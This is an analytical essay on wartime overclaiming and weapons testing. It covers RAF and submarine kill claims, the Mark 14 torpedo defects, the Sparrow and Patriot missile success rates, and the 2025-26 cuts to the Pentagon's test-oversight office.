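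The Dornier bomber that nine pilots claimed shows how hard it could be to say who had shot an aircraft down. Hurricanes of No. 310 (Czechoslovak) Squadron attacked it over London, killing two of its crew, and the other three bailed out. Sergeant Ray Holmes of No. 504 Squadron then saw it burning and heading for Buckingham Palace. He had run out of ammunition and did not know that the crew had gone, so he flew his Hurricane into it and cut off its tail. The front of the bomber landed outside Victoria Station. His squadron's combat report that afternoon says only that Holmes "baled out and landed safely". The reporting system could therefore omit a collision that hundreds of Londoners had watched, as well as record one bomber nine times.

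Philip Noel-Baker, the minister who presented the German figures to Parliament in 1947, said that Fighter Command had made its claims in good faith. He had an interest in defending his own service, but the circumstances support him. Even honest pilots would have produced duplicate claims, and nobody at headquarters checked the squadrons' claims against each other before adding them up. The ratio also jumped on the most crowded day, which fits honest confusion better than habitual lying, although a single day is weak evidence.

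The errors also distorted comparisons between days. Fighter Command actually shot down more aircraft on 15 and 18 August than on 15 September, the day Britain commemorates.

### American submarine claims and Japanese losses

Histories of the Pacific war usually say that the American submarine force estimated it had sunk about 4,000 ships, totalling about 10 million tons. Submarine captains were even less able than pilots to see the results of their attacks. They often fired at night and then dived to escape the escorts, and some faulty torpedoes exploded before reaching the target.

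In January 1943 the heads of the US Army and Navy agreed to form a committee of four Navy and three Army members to assess enemy shipping losses. According to the foreword of the Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee's *Japanese Naval and Merchant Shipping Losses During World War II* (1947), the members agreed unanimously on the losses in the final report. Their evidence included lists from the Japanese navy ministry and Japanese shipowners, captured documents, interrogations of prisoners, and aerial photographs. The rule of unanimity made the rivalry between the services useful, since the Army had no reason to let the Navy claim a ship that Army airmen had bombed.

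The committee's tables, *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses*, credit American submarines with 1,314 vessels totalling 5,320,094 tons. The submarine force's wartime estimate was therefore about 3.0 times the committee's figure by number of ships, but only 1.9 times by tonnage. The committee found that Japan had lost 3,032 vessels and 10.6 million tons to all causes, including aircraft, mines and accidents. The submarine force alone had claimed more ships than that and nearly as many tons.

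The two ratios differ because the claimed ships that the committee did not credit were small. The wartime estimate implies an average of 2,500 tons per ship, while the ships the committee credited averaged about 4,000. The 2,700 or so it did not credit would have averaged only about 1,700 tons. These averages are calculated from round numbers, but they suggest that part of the gap comes from the committee's rules, which gave submarines no credit for sinking merchant ships under 500 tons. Tonnage is therefore the fairer comparison, since small ships add little to it, and by tonnage the submarine force claimed nearly twice what it had sunk.

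The committee was sure that 55 of the vessels in the submarines' total had sunk, but marked a submarine as only the "probable" cause. These vessels make up about 4% of the total by number and by tonnage, so removing them would barely change the result.

The Naval Submarine League's *JANAC Submarine Credits Revised* summarises later research by John D. Alden, a retired naval commander. Alden used decoded Japanese radio messages, which the government had since declassified, and Japanese publications that few American historians could read. He concluded that the committee (JANAC) had failed to credit submarines with about 130 ships and had wrongly credited them with about 60 others.

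The committee omitted some sinkings because its rules excluded German ships and the small civilian vessels that the Japanese navy had converted for war. Alden identified 56 picket boats, mostly former fishing craft with a few guns, that submarines had sunk and the committee had not counted. In its first months, however, the committee had credited submarines with sinking "Unknown Marus" (*maru* is a common ending in the names of Japanese merchant ships). It soon demanded more evidence, but 26 of these early credits remained in the final report. Alden resolved all but 11.

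Duplicate claims were a problem at sea as well as in the air, because several submarines often attacked the same convoy. Alden separated their claims by matching three records. The RAF had no time for this kind of matching in September 1940. Submarine patrol reports give the time at which each captain fired, Japanese records give the time at which each ship was hit, and the committee's list gives the position of each sinking. Where the times did not match, the committee had probably credited the wrong attack.

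Alden's changes add a net of about 70 ships, or 5%, which still leaves the wartime estimate nearly three times too high. The credits for individual submarines were much less reliable than the total. Alden thought the credits for 143 submarines needed revision or serious questioning, but many of the errors cancelled out in the total.

The committee counted ships and tons, which don't show how many troops the submarines killed. According to HistoryNet, an updated edition of Alden's data, published with Craig McDonald in 2009, made it possible to add up the deaths of Japanese troops at sea. American submarines killed at least 97,342 Japanese soldiers.

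A confirmed sinking could also be a disaster for the Allies. In July 1942 the submarine *Sturgeon* sank the *Montevideo Maru* without knowing that it carried 1,053 Australian prisoners of war and civilian internees, all of whom died. In May 1943 *Pollock* sank a ship taking an army battalion to replace a larger and better-armed Japanese naval unit on Tarawa. The naval unit stayed, and HistoryNet argues that far fewer US Marines would have died in the landings that November if the battalion had replaced it.

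### Whether rivalry raised the claims

All three groups had reasons to report success, but these comparisons cannot show whether rivalry made their claims more inflated. That would require a comparison with similar people who faced less rivalry.

*Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2021) compares pilots under more and less rivalry. It covers 5,081 German day-fighter pilots, who had 54,835 confirmed victories between them. Victories determined a pilot's standing, and the leading pilots watched one another closely. During the Battle of Britain, Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, summoned Werner Mölders to Berlin for three days of meetings. Mölders agreed to go only if his rival Adolf Galland was grounded for three days too, and Göring gave the order.

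The German armed forces' daily bulletin occasionally praised a pilot by name. Ager and colleagues studied pilots who had once served in his squadron but had since moved elsewhere. They did not share his current missions or local weather, but they were likely to compare themselves with him. In ordinary months they averaged 0.7 victories and 2.7% of them died. In months when the bulletin praised a former comrade, they averaged 1.4 victories and more than 4.1% died. With controls for the pilot, squadron, month and type of aircraft, the increase in victories fell to about 0.4 a month.

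As a further check, the researchers identified pilots with similar records whom the bulletin could have praised but did not. Over the six months after a real mention, the praised pilot's former comrades scored 0.31 more victories a month than expected from the comparison group, and their risk of leaving the data, usually by death, was nearly three times as high. There was still an effect on victories when the praised pilot and his former comrade were flying from bases hundreds of miles apart, so shared local conditions are an unlikely explanation.

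The study therefore gives good evidence that rivalry changed how pilots behaved, but it cannot establish how much of the increase was in aircraft actually shot down. A "victory" in the data is a claim that the German air force had confirmed, and the researchers did not match these claims with Allied losses. If confirmed claims rise by 50%, pilots may have shot down 50% more aircraft, or the same number while the overclaiming ratio rose from, say, 1.5 to 2.25. The abstract of Ager and colleagues' earlier draft described the data more exactly, as "victory claims" rather than the "aerial victories" of the published abstract.

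Confirmation removed some claims. Each one needed a witness who had seen the aircraft destroyed or its pilot bail out, and investigators routinely visited crash sites on German territory. The German air force credited the pilot Heinz Knoke with 33 victories and refused to confirm 19 more, or 37% of what he had claimed. But investigators could not visit wrecks behind Soviet lines or in the Channel, and two pilots who claimed the same aircraft could each have a witness. Ager and colleagues acknowledge signs that both the German and Western air forces overclaimed, which they think probably came more from the confusion of combat than from systematic dishonesty.

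The deaths are the best evidence that pilots did more than file extra claims, because exaggerating a report does not put a pilot in danger. If pilots had flown as before and only claimed more, the number of deaths per day with a victory would have fallen, but it rose by more than five percentage points. Surviving logbooks also support this, although the sample is small. Among 14 pilots whose former comrades received a mention, the share of flights that were combat missions rose by more than 15 percentage points.

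The evidence is weakest for the best pilots, who account for the largest increase in victories. After a former comrade's mention, the top fifth gained about one extra victory a month, but their deaths did not rise by a statistically significant amount. They may have been skilled enough to turn extra effort into real victories at little extra risk, or their reputations may have made their claims easier to confirm. Taking greater risks could also have increased honest errors, since a pilot who attacks from a poor position or chases a second target has less time to watch the first one fall.

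The German claims list gives a date, a grid reference and an aircraft type, so researchers could in principle compare it with Allied loss records. If the share of claims with a matching loss fell after a mention, rivalry would have increased overclaiming as well as effort. The study supports the view that status competition makes people try harder and die more often, but without that comparison it doesn't show whether competition also makes their reports less accurate.

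### What the corrections changed

The Butt Report had the greatest effect because it arrived while commanders could still act on it. Churchill told Portal that it was "a very serious paper" and asked for proposals. Portal doubted the exact figures but agreed that improving night bombing was perhaps the RAF's greatest operational problem. The RAF had worried about how accurately crews aimed their bombs, and now saw that most crews were not finding the target. It put more effort into navigation. Electronic aids such as Gee and Oboe, some of which were already in development, later made bombing more accurate.

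The dates give some reason to doubt that Butt's report caused Britain's turn to area bombing, the attack on whole towns, in February 1942. Many histories treat it as the cause, which the historian Overy calls a "common assumption" in *Bomber Command and the Lessons of the Blitz 1940-1941*. But under the directive of 9 July 1941, almost six weeks before the report, Peirse already had orders to attack Hamburg, Bremen and other large towns on nights without enough moonlight to bomb the railway yards. Butt's figures made the precision attacks on the yards hard to defend.

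In September 1941 the Air Ministry drew up a plan to destroy 43 German towns with 4,000 heavy bombers. This time the planners assumed that only a quarter of the aircraft sent would attack the target, so they allowed for 75,000 tons of bombs leaving the ground each month in order to drop 18,750. Correcting that figure did not make them more cautious about the effect of the bombing, and their estimate of it was much more speculative. They had calculated that the German raid on Coventry cut the city's activity by 63% for a morning, with recovery taking 35 days, and concluded that six such raids in succession would put a town beyond recovery. Portal told Churchill that the force could break Germany in six months.

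Churchill no longer accepted such arithmetic. He replied that if only a quarter of the bombs hit their targets, perfect accuracy would be worth as much as a force four times the size. In a later note he warned that "the Air Staff would make a mistake to put their claim too high". He recalled that before the war their predictions had led the government to provide 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties, of which it never needed more than 6,000. The number of beds provided is uncertain, because his memoirs give 250,000. He did not cancel the bomber programme. But on 7 November Bomber Command lost 37 of the 400 aircraft it sent out, and within a week the Air Staff ordered Peirse to conserve his force until the spring.

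According to an official history published by the Government of Canada, Harris then turned from the Ruhr, which had proved too difficult, to Lübeck, an old wooden port on the Baltic that was poorly defended and easy to recognise from the air. His bombers attacked it with great success in March 1942, under a nearly full moon. In the same month Cherwell, who had commissioned Butt's study, forecast what bombing German housing could achieve. Patrick Blackett, a physicist advising the Navy, said that this forecast was 600% too high.

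The correction of the Battle of Britain figures came too late to affect any operation. Noel-Baker told Parliament that it did not diminish the pilots' achievement, and in one sense he was right, because the German air force had failed to win control of the air, however many aircraft it had lost. The German side's own mistakes did it more harm. Its pilots also overclaimed, its intelligence officers underestimated the number of British fighters, and its aircrews came to London on 15 September believing that the RAF was down to its last 50. Devitt writes that seeing five squadrons in formation damaged their morale.

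The American committee's report also arrived after the fighting, so it mainly affected reputations. It cut the submarine force's claimed tonnage almost in half but confirmed that submarines had sunk more Japanese shipping than all other American weapons combined. Most later books on the campaign relied on its list of each submarine's sinkings. The Navy had still not reopened the assessments about half a century later, when the Naval Submarine League described Alden's findings.

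## Weapons tested by their users instead of their makers

For most of the first two years of the Pacific war, American submarines relied on the Mark 14, a torpedo that ran too deep, tended to explode too early and often failed to explode when it hit. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied it, trusted its own prewar tests and was slow to believe the crews' complaints. Patrol reports could not settle the argument, but the submarine force eventually did so with its own tests. It fired torpedoes through a fishing net to measure their depth, then fired them at a cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto a steel plate to find out why they failed to explode.

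### How the makers tested the Mark 14

The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, developed, built and tested the Mark 14. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, which the Naval Submarine League compares to the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine, so the Navy took care not to lose any. Test torpedoes carried water instead of explosive in their heads and expelled it at the end of the run, so that they floated up for reuse. In fleet exercises, crews set the torpedo to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging either, and nobody checked how far under it went. According to Cox's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (2017), from the Navy's history office, the Navy did not test production torpedoes against an actual target before the war.

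The Mark 14 torpedo's secret Mark 6 exploder sensed a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead beneath the keel, where ships had no armour. It could also set off the warhead on contact. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance tested it with a live warhead only twice, both times in 1926. One torpedo sank an old submarine and the other failed. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) says the Bureau declared the programme a success on the basis of these two shots. One success in two attempts is compatible with almost any true success rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%.

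Newport did test how deep torpedoes ran, but its recorder shared a fault with the torpedo. Both the recorder and the torpedo's depth control worked by sensing water pressure, which rises with depth but also changes where water flows past a moving torpedo. The Naval Submarine League explains that both sensors sat where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount. The depth control therefore steered the torpedo too deep, while the recorder showed it running at the right depth.

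The depth recorder's error appeared only at speed, so checking the recorder in a tank of still water would not have revealed it. The error grew with the square of the speed and was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33. At 45 knots, the oncoming water presses on the nose as hard as water 88 feet deep, and an error of one-eighth of that pressure is enough to make a torpedo run 11 feet too deep. Newport had also made the warheads heavier without adding the same weight to the exercise heads, so torpedoes ran deeper in war than in tests.

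*Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's own wartime history, describes three warnings and concludes that the Bureau's corrective steps in 1939 were inadequate. In 1938 half the torpedoes that a destroyer command fired off California failed, and many surfaced with mud on their heads from a seabed 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets to find their true depth, but discounted the results when they contradicted the recorder. In 1939 a visiting physicist found four causes of premature explosions in the Mark 6 and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing it properly.

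### The net at Albany

In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippines fired at least 96 Mark 14s in 45 attacks and sank three ships. The Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor in January 1942 to investigate. Matthews quotes a staff officer there who recalled that the team's leader set a torpedo's gyroscope backwards during an inspection, found no fault in the crews' procedures and blamed the crews anyway. The officer was hardly impartial, but the Bureau kept insisting that the torpedoes ran at the right depth.

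Newport's tests in October 1941 had already suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the submarine commands did not hear of this at the time. Further tests in February and March 1942 confirmed the four-foot error, and the Bureau sent a general notice at the end of April.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, suspected a larger error. On 20 June 1942 his men hung a fishing net in the water at Albany, and the submarine *Skipjack* fired a torpedo at it from 850 yards. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* reports that the torpedo, set to run at 10 feet, cut a hole in the net at 25 feet. More shots gave similar results, with an average error of about 11 feet.

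The Bureau objected that Lockwood's torpedoes were out of trim, meaning their weight was not distributed as it would be with a live warhead. The objection was reasonable, since badly matched exercise heads had helped to spoil Newport's own tests. Lockwood altered the heads to meet it, fired again and got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened, and on 1 August the Bureau accepted that the Mark 14 ran 10 feet too deep.

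American submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat before the net test. When a torpedo missed a ship, it might have run too deep, the captain might have misjudged the ship's speed, or the ship might have turned. Nobody could tell from the patrol reports which had happened, so the Bureau could always blame the captain. In the test, the net was stationary, and the hole showed how deep the torpedo was when it passed through, whatever its instruments recorded.

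### How each defect hid the next

As long as torpedoes ran too deep, nobody could judge the magnetic exploder fairly, because many passed too far below the ship for it to work. Early in 1942 the Bureau made matters worse by advising crews to set torpedoes with magnetic exploders to run 10 feet beneath the keel, which in practice meant 20 feet. Sometimes a torpedo meant to strike a ship's side passed underneath instead and the magnetic exploder set it off there, so a faulty weapon appeared to have worked.

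Correcting the depth exposed the second defect. Torpedoes now approached at the level of the hull and entered the ship's magnetic field from the side, and some exploded about 50 feet short. The column of water looked like a perfect hit through a periscope, and captains reported sinking ships that had escaped undamaged. Submariners thought about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau, working from combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2%. Neither side could prove its case from what captains had seen.

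The exploder's performance also varied with latitude. It responded to changes in the horizontal part of the earth's magnetic field, which a ship disturbs most sharply where the field points steeply downwards, as at Newport. The exploder was less dependable closer to the equator, where much of the submarine war took place.

The Navy had told captains to rely on the magnetic exploder so that they could sink each ship with one torpedo and save scarce stock. When captains asked to switch it off, their superiors refused. Cox reports that some switched it off anyway and then inflated the tonnage of their targets to justify firing more torpedoes at each. Unlike misjudging an explosion, this exaggeration was deliberate. Cox gives no figure for how often it happened. It could have raised the tonnage that submarines claimed, but not the number of ships.

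Lockwood, by then commanding the submarines at Pearl Harbor, collected reports from his captains, along with decoded Japanese messages that mentioned premature explosions. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disconnect the magnetic feature. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had worked on the exploder's development and now held Lockwood's old command in Australia, was not under Nimitz, and his submarines kept using the feature until the spring of 1944.

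Crews at Pearl Harbor now depended on the contact mechanism, and the third defect became obvious. On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* crippled one of Japan's largest tankers with its first two salvos. The captain, Dan Daspit, then fired repeatedly at the motionless ship, but none of these torpedoes exploded. After firing 15 in all, he took his last one back to Pearl Harbor for examination.

That torpedo turned out to be in good condition, so Lockwood had others fired at the underwater cliffs of Kahoolawe, an uninhabited Hawaiian island, until one failed to explode. A diver attached a line to the live warhead, and technicians took it apart. The firing pin had moved but not struck hard enough to set off the charge.

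To find out why, the submariners filled ten warheads with concrete, fitted them with exploders and dropped them 90 feet onto a steel plate. An object falling that far reaches about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's top speed. Seven of the ten exploders failed. When the men tilted the plate so that the warhead struck a glancing blow, the exploders worked every time.

The contact mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but a square hit at 46.3 knots produced almost twice the force, which jammed or bent the firing pin's guides. The best shots, those that struck a ship's side at a right angle, were therefore the most likely to fail.

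The patrol records had suggested a much lower failure rate. In mid-1943 the submarine force at Pearl Harbor reported only nine contact-exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes, over 600 of which it counted as hits. Even as a share of hits, that is about 1.5%. Many captains could not tell a dud from a miss in the dark. Ten drops were too few to measure the failure rate precisely, but enough to show that it was not small. If only a tenth of square hits had been duds, a ten-drop test would have produced seven or more failures about once in 110,000 tries.

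A lighter firing pin, which pressed less heavily on its guides, fixed the problem. The submarine *Barb* left Pearl Harbor on 30 September 1943 with 20 modified torpedoes, and by mid-October every submarine leaving the base carried them.

### The Bureau's defence

*Torpedoes* attributes the Bureau's reluctance to believe the crews to misplaced confidence, not a cover-up. The Bureau received contradictory evidence. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes and others with less than 10%, using the same equipment, so human error was a plausible explanation. The report of only nine contact failures also came from the submarine force, not the Bureau.

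The chapter also says that the Mark 14 was getting better results than British or German torpedoes even before the depth correction. This evidence is weaker than it appears because it presumably depends on wartime reports of hits, and official reports of torpedo performance were inaccurate, according to the chapter.

The Bureau also did more to fix the weapon than submariners later acknowledged. While Lockwood's men were dropping warheads, the Bureau was firing torpedoes at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay and found the same fault in the firing pin. It then combined the submariners' lighter pin with a stronger spring. The Naval Submarine League quotes a veteran's claim that the operating forces solved all three problems without help from Newport or Washington, and calls it an overstatement.

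The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*, by the son of a physicist who worked on exploders during the war, defends the Bureau using records that the government declassified in 1996. It describes new versions of the Mark 6 with electrical detonators and a successor that coped with changes in latitude, and argues that the Bureau was neither unresponsive nor bumbling. However, the manuals it cites date from October 1944 and later, a year or more after the submariners' repairs. They are good evidence that the Bureau learned from the failure, but do little to excuse the delay of 1942 and 1943. *A New Perspective* itself calls the first two years of the war the torpedo's real test period.

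The German and Japanese navies offer a rough comparison. German torpedoes had almost the same three faults, and courts martial convicted four senior officers over them. Japan had tested its torpedoes extensively against real ships and entered the war with reliable ones. Rear Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, wrote in a directive to Newport that the inadequate testing of American torpedoes reflected discredit on both the station and the Bureau. He forbade the adoption of any torpedo device before it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

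### The Sparrow missile in Vietnam

The AIM-7 Sparrow, a radar-guided missile carried by American F-4 fighters, shows how a test can mislead even if its instruments are accurate. Its designers intended it for use against bombers, and its trials before the Vietnam War relied heavily on drones that flew straight and level at high altitude. Accounts of the results differ, but they generally put the expected success rate well above half. During the war, American crews fired about 600 Sparrows. Roughly one in six hit, and fewer than one in ten destroyed an aircraft.

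Crews usually had to identify an aircraft by eye before firing, so they lost the advantage of a long-range missile. They fired at small fighters that were turning hard, often at low altitude and sometimes from too close for the missile to arm and steer. They also had to keep their radar on the target until the missile arrived. Heat, damp and repeated flights damaged electronics that specialists had carefully prepared for the trials.

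Moderate losses at each step can make a weapon much less reliable overall. Suppose that five things must go right in turn: the radar locks on, the motor fires, the missile guides, the fuse works and the warhead does enough damage. If each succeeds 94% of the time in trials, the missile succeeds 73% of the time (0.94⁵). If each falls to 62% in combat, the missile succeeds 9% of the time (0.62⁵). In this example, which uses invented rates, the missile loses seven-eighths of its effectiveness although each step loses only about a third.

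Some of the gap comes from counting success per missile. Crews often fired two Sparrows at one aircraft, so even a perfect attack could score only 50%. The success rate per attack would be higher, but still far below the rate in trials. Crews also lowered the combat rate by taking shots they knew were poor, which a test director would not have allowed.

In 1968 the US Navy had Captain Frank Ault review its air-to-air missiles. He found that Navy and Air Force crews had achieved about one kill for every ten attempts to fire, counting Sparrows and heat-seeking Sidewinders together. He looked for causes at every stage from design and manufacture to maintenance and training, and his review led to the Navy's Topgun school for fighter crews.

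A controlled test can isolate a fault because the testers hold everything else constant. For the same reason, its success rate applies only to the conditions it reproduces. The drop tests showed why the Mark 14 failed, but nobody could have calculated from them how many torpedoes were duds in combat, since that also depended on how many struck at an angle. The Sparrow's trials may have correctly measured its performance against a steady, high-flying bomber, but they were wrongly used to predict how it would do against a turning fighter.

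### An independent test office

Blandy's directive covered only torpedoes, and the American armed services went on judging their own weapons. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to supervise their testing, an idea the Senate approved by 91 votes to 5. Legislators were concerned that the services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites as examples the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed in tests.

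The services still conduct the tests. DOT&E oversees the testing and, before full production begins, reports on whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. By law, the director has access to the Defense Department records the job requires and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The law also requires an annual report, and if the director classifies it or restricts its circulation, Congress must receive an unclassified, unrestricted version at the same time. The office is independent of the manufacturers and the services, but not of the Secretary, who controls its staff and budget.

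In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. He argued that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that the number of employees, including service members, fell from 94 to 45. Authorised civilian positions, including vacancies, fell by 76%, from 126 to 30. Former officials told Defense One that the change might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions but might not affect safety.

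In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that reorganising the office had streamlined some processes but reduced its capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They told GAO that troops were now at greater risk of receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Their view of the risk may be biased, since they have an interest in the size of their office, but the loss of people and data is not a matter of opinion. Some positions have since returned, and GAO lists 45 civilian posts in January 2026.

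The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, since the office removed some programmes because they had finished testing, merged with others or ended. In February 2026 the office was also overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for developing weapons. Its staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

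The office published its latest annual report in March 2026. On 30 July it removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its public website. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says that the director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, and that the Pentagon feared other countries would use AI to search the reports for vulnerabilities.

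The concern has some basis, because a list of a weapon's weaknesses is useful to an enemy as well as to the legislators who pay for it. But the reports were already unclassified, and outsiders have few other ways to check what the services and manufacturers say about their weapons. In August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argued that the removal appeared to break federal law. It also found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, accessible to anyone who knew the addresses, and it posted its own copies.

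## The dispute over the Patriot missile from 1991 to 2026

The Gulf War of 1991 tested the US Army's Patriot missile more realistically than any test range could, but the Army recorded very little of it. The Army first reported that Patriots had stopped 96% of the Iraqi Scud missiles they engaged, then lowered the figure to 69% and later to 59%. Two physicists who studied news footage of the battles found no clear case of a Patriot destroying a Scud's warhead. The two sides never settled the dispute, and a similar one began in 2026, when the United States and its allies fired more than a thousand Patriots in the war with Iran.

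### Three success rates for one war

The Army first deployed Patriot in 1982 to shoot down aircraft, and in the late 1980s adapted it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It had only a handful of the newest version when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so the manufacturer, Raytheon, built more around the clock. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) estimates that about 80 Scuds landed in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot engaged about 44 of them, 16 over Israel and 28 over Saudi Arabia. An engagement includes all the interceptors fired at one Scud, often two or more.

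In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon's Patriot factory that the missile had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. The Army had briefed him on the missile's success, according to *Najgore čuvana tajna američke vojske, koliko je Patriot učinkovit u borbi?* (2026), a summary by the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje of an article by the defence analyst Winslow Wheeler. The Army's figure of 96% came from a slightly later count of 45 out of 47, which appears in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993). At a congressional hearing in April 1992, an Army general explained that "intercepted" had meant only that a Patriot and a Scud crossed paths in the sky, which could happen without the Patriot damaging anything.

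By May 1991 the Army had lowered the rate to 69%. Its first full study, reported that December, relied on data from Patriot control units and on inspections of the craters where Scuds landed. The Army was now trying to judge what had happened to each Scud, but it kept the study classified and later withdrew it, so outsiders cannot say exactly what counted as success.

The 59% figure comes from the Army's second study, from April 1992, which counted 26 successes and 18 failures. In 22 of the successes, the Army judged that Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead. The other four were "mission kills": two Scuds that Patriot had supposedly knocked off course and two whose warheads exploded with much less than their full force. If the mission kills are counted as failures, the rate falls to 50%.

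All three rates are per engagement. Lewis and Postol's figures imply that the Army fired about 87 interceptors at Scuds, or two per engagement. Even if all 26 successes were real, only about 30% of these interceptors succeeded.

### Why a miss could look like a hit

The Patriot of 1991 exploded near its target and threw out 50-gram metal pellets, which could destroy a warhead within about 5 to 10 metres. A Patriot that failed to find its target blew itself up after a set delay, so people on the ground saw an explosion in the sky whether it had succeeded or failed.

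The Scuds made this more confusing. Iraq had doubled their range by lengthening their fuel tanks and cutting the weight of their warheads by about two-thirds. As a result, they came down faster and less steadily than the original Soviet missile, and many broke up on their own. A spectator who saw a flash and then a shower of glowing wreckage had good reason to think the flash had caused the wreckage. Meanwhile, the warhead could continue to the ground and explode about ten seconds later.

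A small timing error was enough to cause a miss. The two missiles approached each other at 3 to 3.5 kilometres a second, or at least 30 metres in a hundredth of a second. The pellets travelled at no more than 2.5 kilometres a second, so they could not catch a Scud that had already passed when the Patriot exploded.

Patriot crews could not rely on their screens either. A kill symbol appeared when the interceptor's signal stopped at the expected moment, but this did not prove that the interceptor had been close to the Scud. Patriot's chief engineer told the General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's audit agency was then called, that the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed for a kill. A detonation so far away would have an extremely low or zero chance of destroying the target, but the system would still record a kill.

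### What the Army could document

The Army did not routinely attach data recorders to its Patriot units, apparently because it feared they would cause malfunctions. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, give another reason: no recorder of the time had enough storage and was also rugged enough for a mobile control station. Robert Stein and John Kantelis worked for Raytheon, and Peter Zimmerman was a physicist who had defended Patriot at the hearing. They add that crews saved a significant amount of data by hand. But crews had to press a button for a printout during an attack, and Sullivan and colleagues found the resulting record far from continuous.

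The search for wreckage in Saudi Arabia was also incomplete. A single Army engineer investigated about a third of the engagements there, days or weeks afterwards, often after people had filled in the craters and removed the debris. If there was no evidence of damage, the Army took that as a sign that Patriot had worked. This biased the success rate upwards, because a warhead that exploded in empty desert could be counted as one that Patriot had destroyed.

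GAO reviewed the second study in September 1992 with access to the classified data. It focused on about 11 engagements, a quarter of the total, in which the Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead. The strongest evidence, such as Patriot fragments or holes in a recovered warhead, supported only about four of these, or 9% of all engagements. The evidence for the other seven, or 16%, was weaker. In some of them, radar showed that a Patriot had come close to the Scud but could not show that it had destroyed the warhead.

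The 9% is the share of engagements in which the Army had the strongest evidence of a kill, though people often quote it as Patriot's success rate. Stein and colleagues point out that GAO never estimated a success rate of its own or called the Army's figure wrong. If the four best-documented kills were the only real ones, the Army's 26 claimed successes would give an overclaiming ratio of 6.5. The true ratio could be much lower, because nobody looked properly for evidence in most of the other cases.

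The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises legislators, also had access to the classified data and reviewed the Army's first study. According to Oslobođenje, CRS concluded that the data could not confirm the success rate with high confidence. CRS did not publish a review of the second study.

### Damage in Israel

The public dispute began when Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in an article published in the winter of 1991–92 that damage in Israel had increased after Patriot arrived. He based the comparison on Israeli press reports. The increase was not statistically significant, but he thought it inconsistent with a success rate of 96%.

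Stein used the same sources and reached the opposite conclusion. By his count, casualties and destroyed buildings fell by 33% to 57%, depending on the statistics used, which would fit the Army's claim of more than 40% success in Israel. The physicists Steve Fetter, George Lewis and Lisbeth Gronlund later studied the question in more detail and concluded only that the evidence did not support claims that Patriot had significantly reduced casualties. Their conclusion is weaker than Postol's because it leaves open the possibility that Patriot did help.

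Damage is a poor measure of interception when so few missiles are involved. One Scud that hits a block of flats can do more harm than several that land in open ground, and casualties also depend on how many people have taken shelter. Robin Ranger, a researcher at Lancaster University, argued from Britain's experience of German V-2 missiles that Israeli casualties were too low to explain without successful interceptions. But a V-2's warhead was about three times as heavy as an Iraqi Scud's.

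Israel's wartime defence minister, Moshe Arens, and military chief of staff, Dan Shomron, said in 1993 that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel, whereas the Army's rate implies six or seven. Their view carries weight because Israeli teams had searched impact sites quickly and systematically, although Israel was also developing its own interceptor. Stein and colleagues say the Army relied heavily on Israeli data and analyses for its assessment. If so, the two governments disagreed partly about how to interpret the same evidence.

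### What the news cameras recorded

Lewis and Postol studied television footage, which the Army had not used in its scoring. Crews had filmed many of the engagements, often from the roofs of their hotels. Their cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud moving at about 2 kilometres a second travelled some 70 metres between frames. Since a Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 metres of the warhead, Lewis and Postol could not measure near misses accurately from the footage. They looked instead for misses too large for this limitation to matter.

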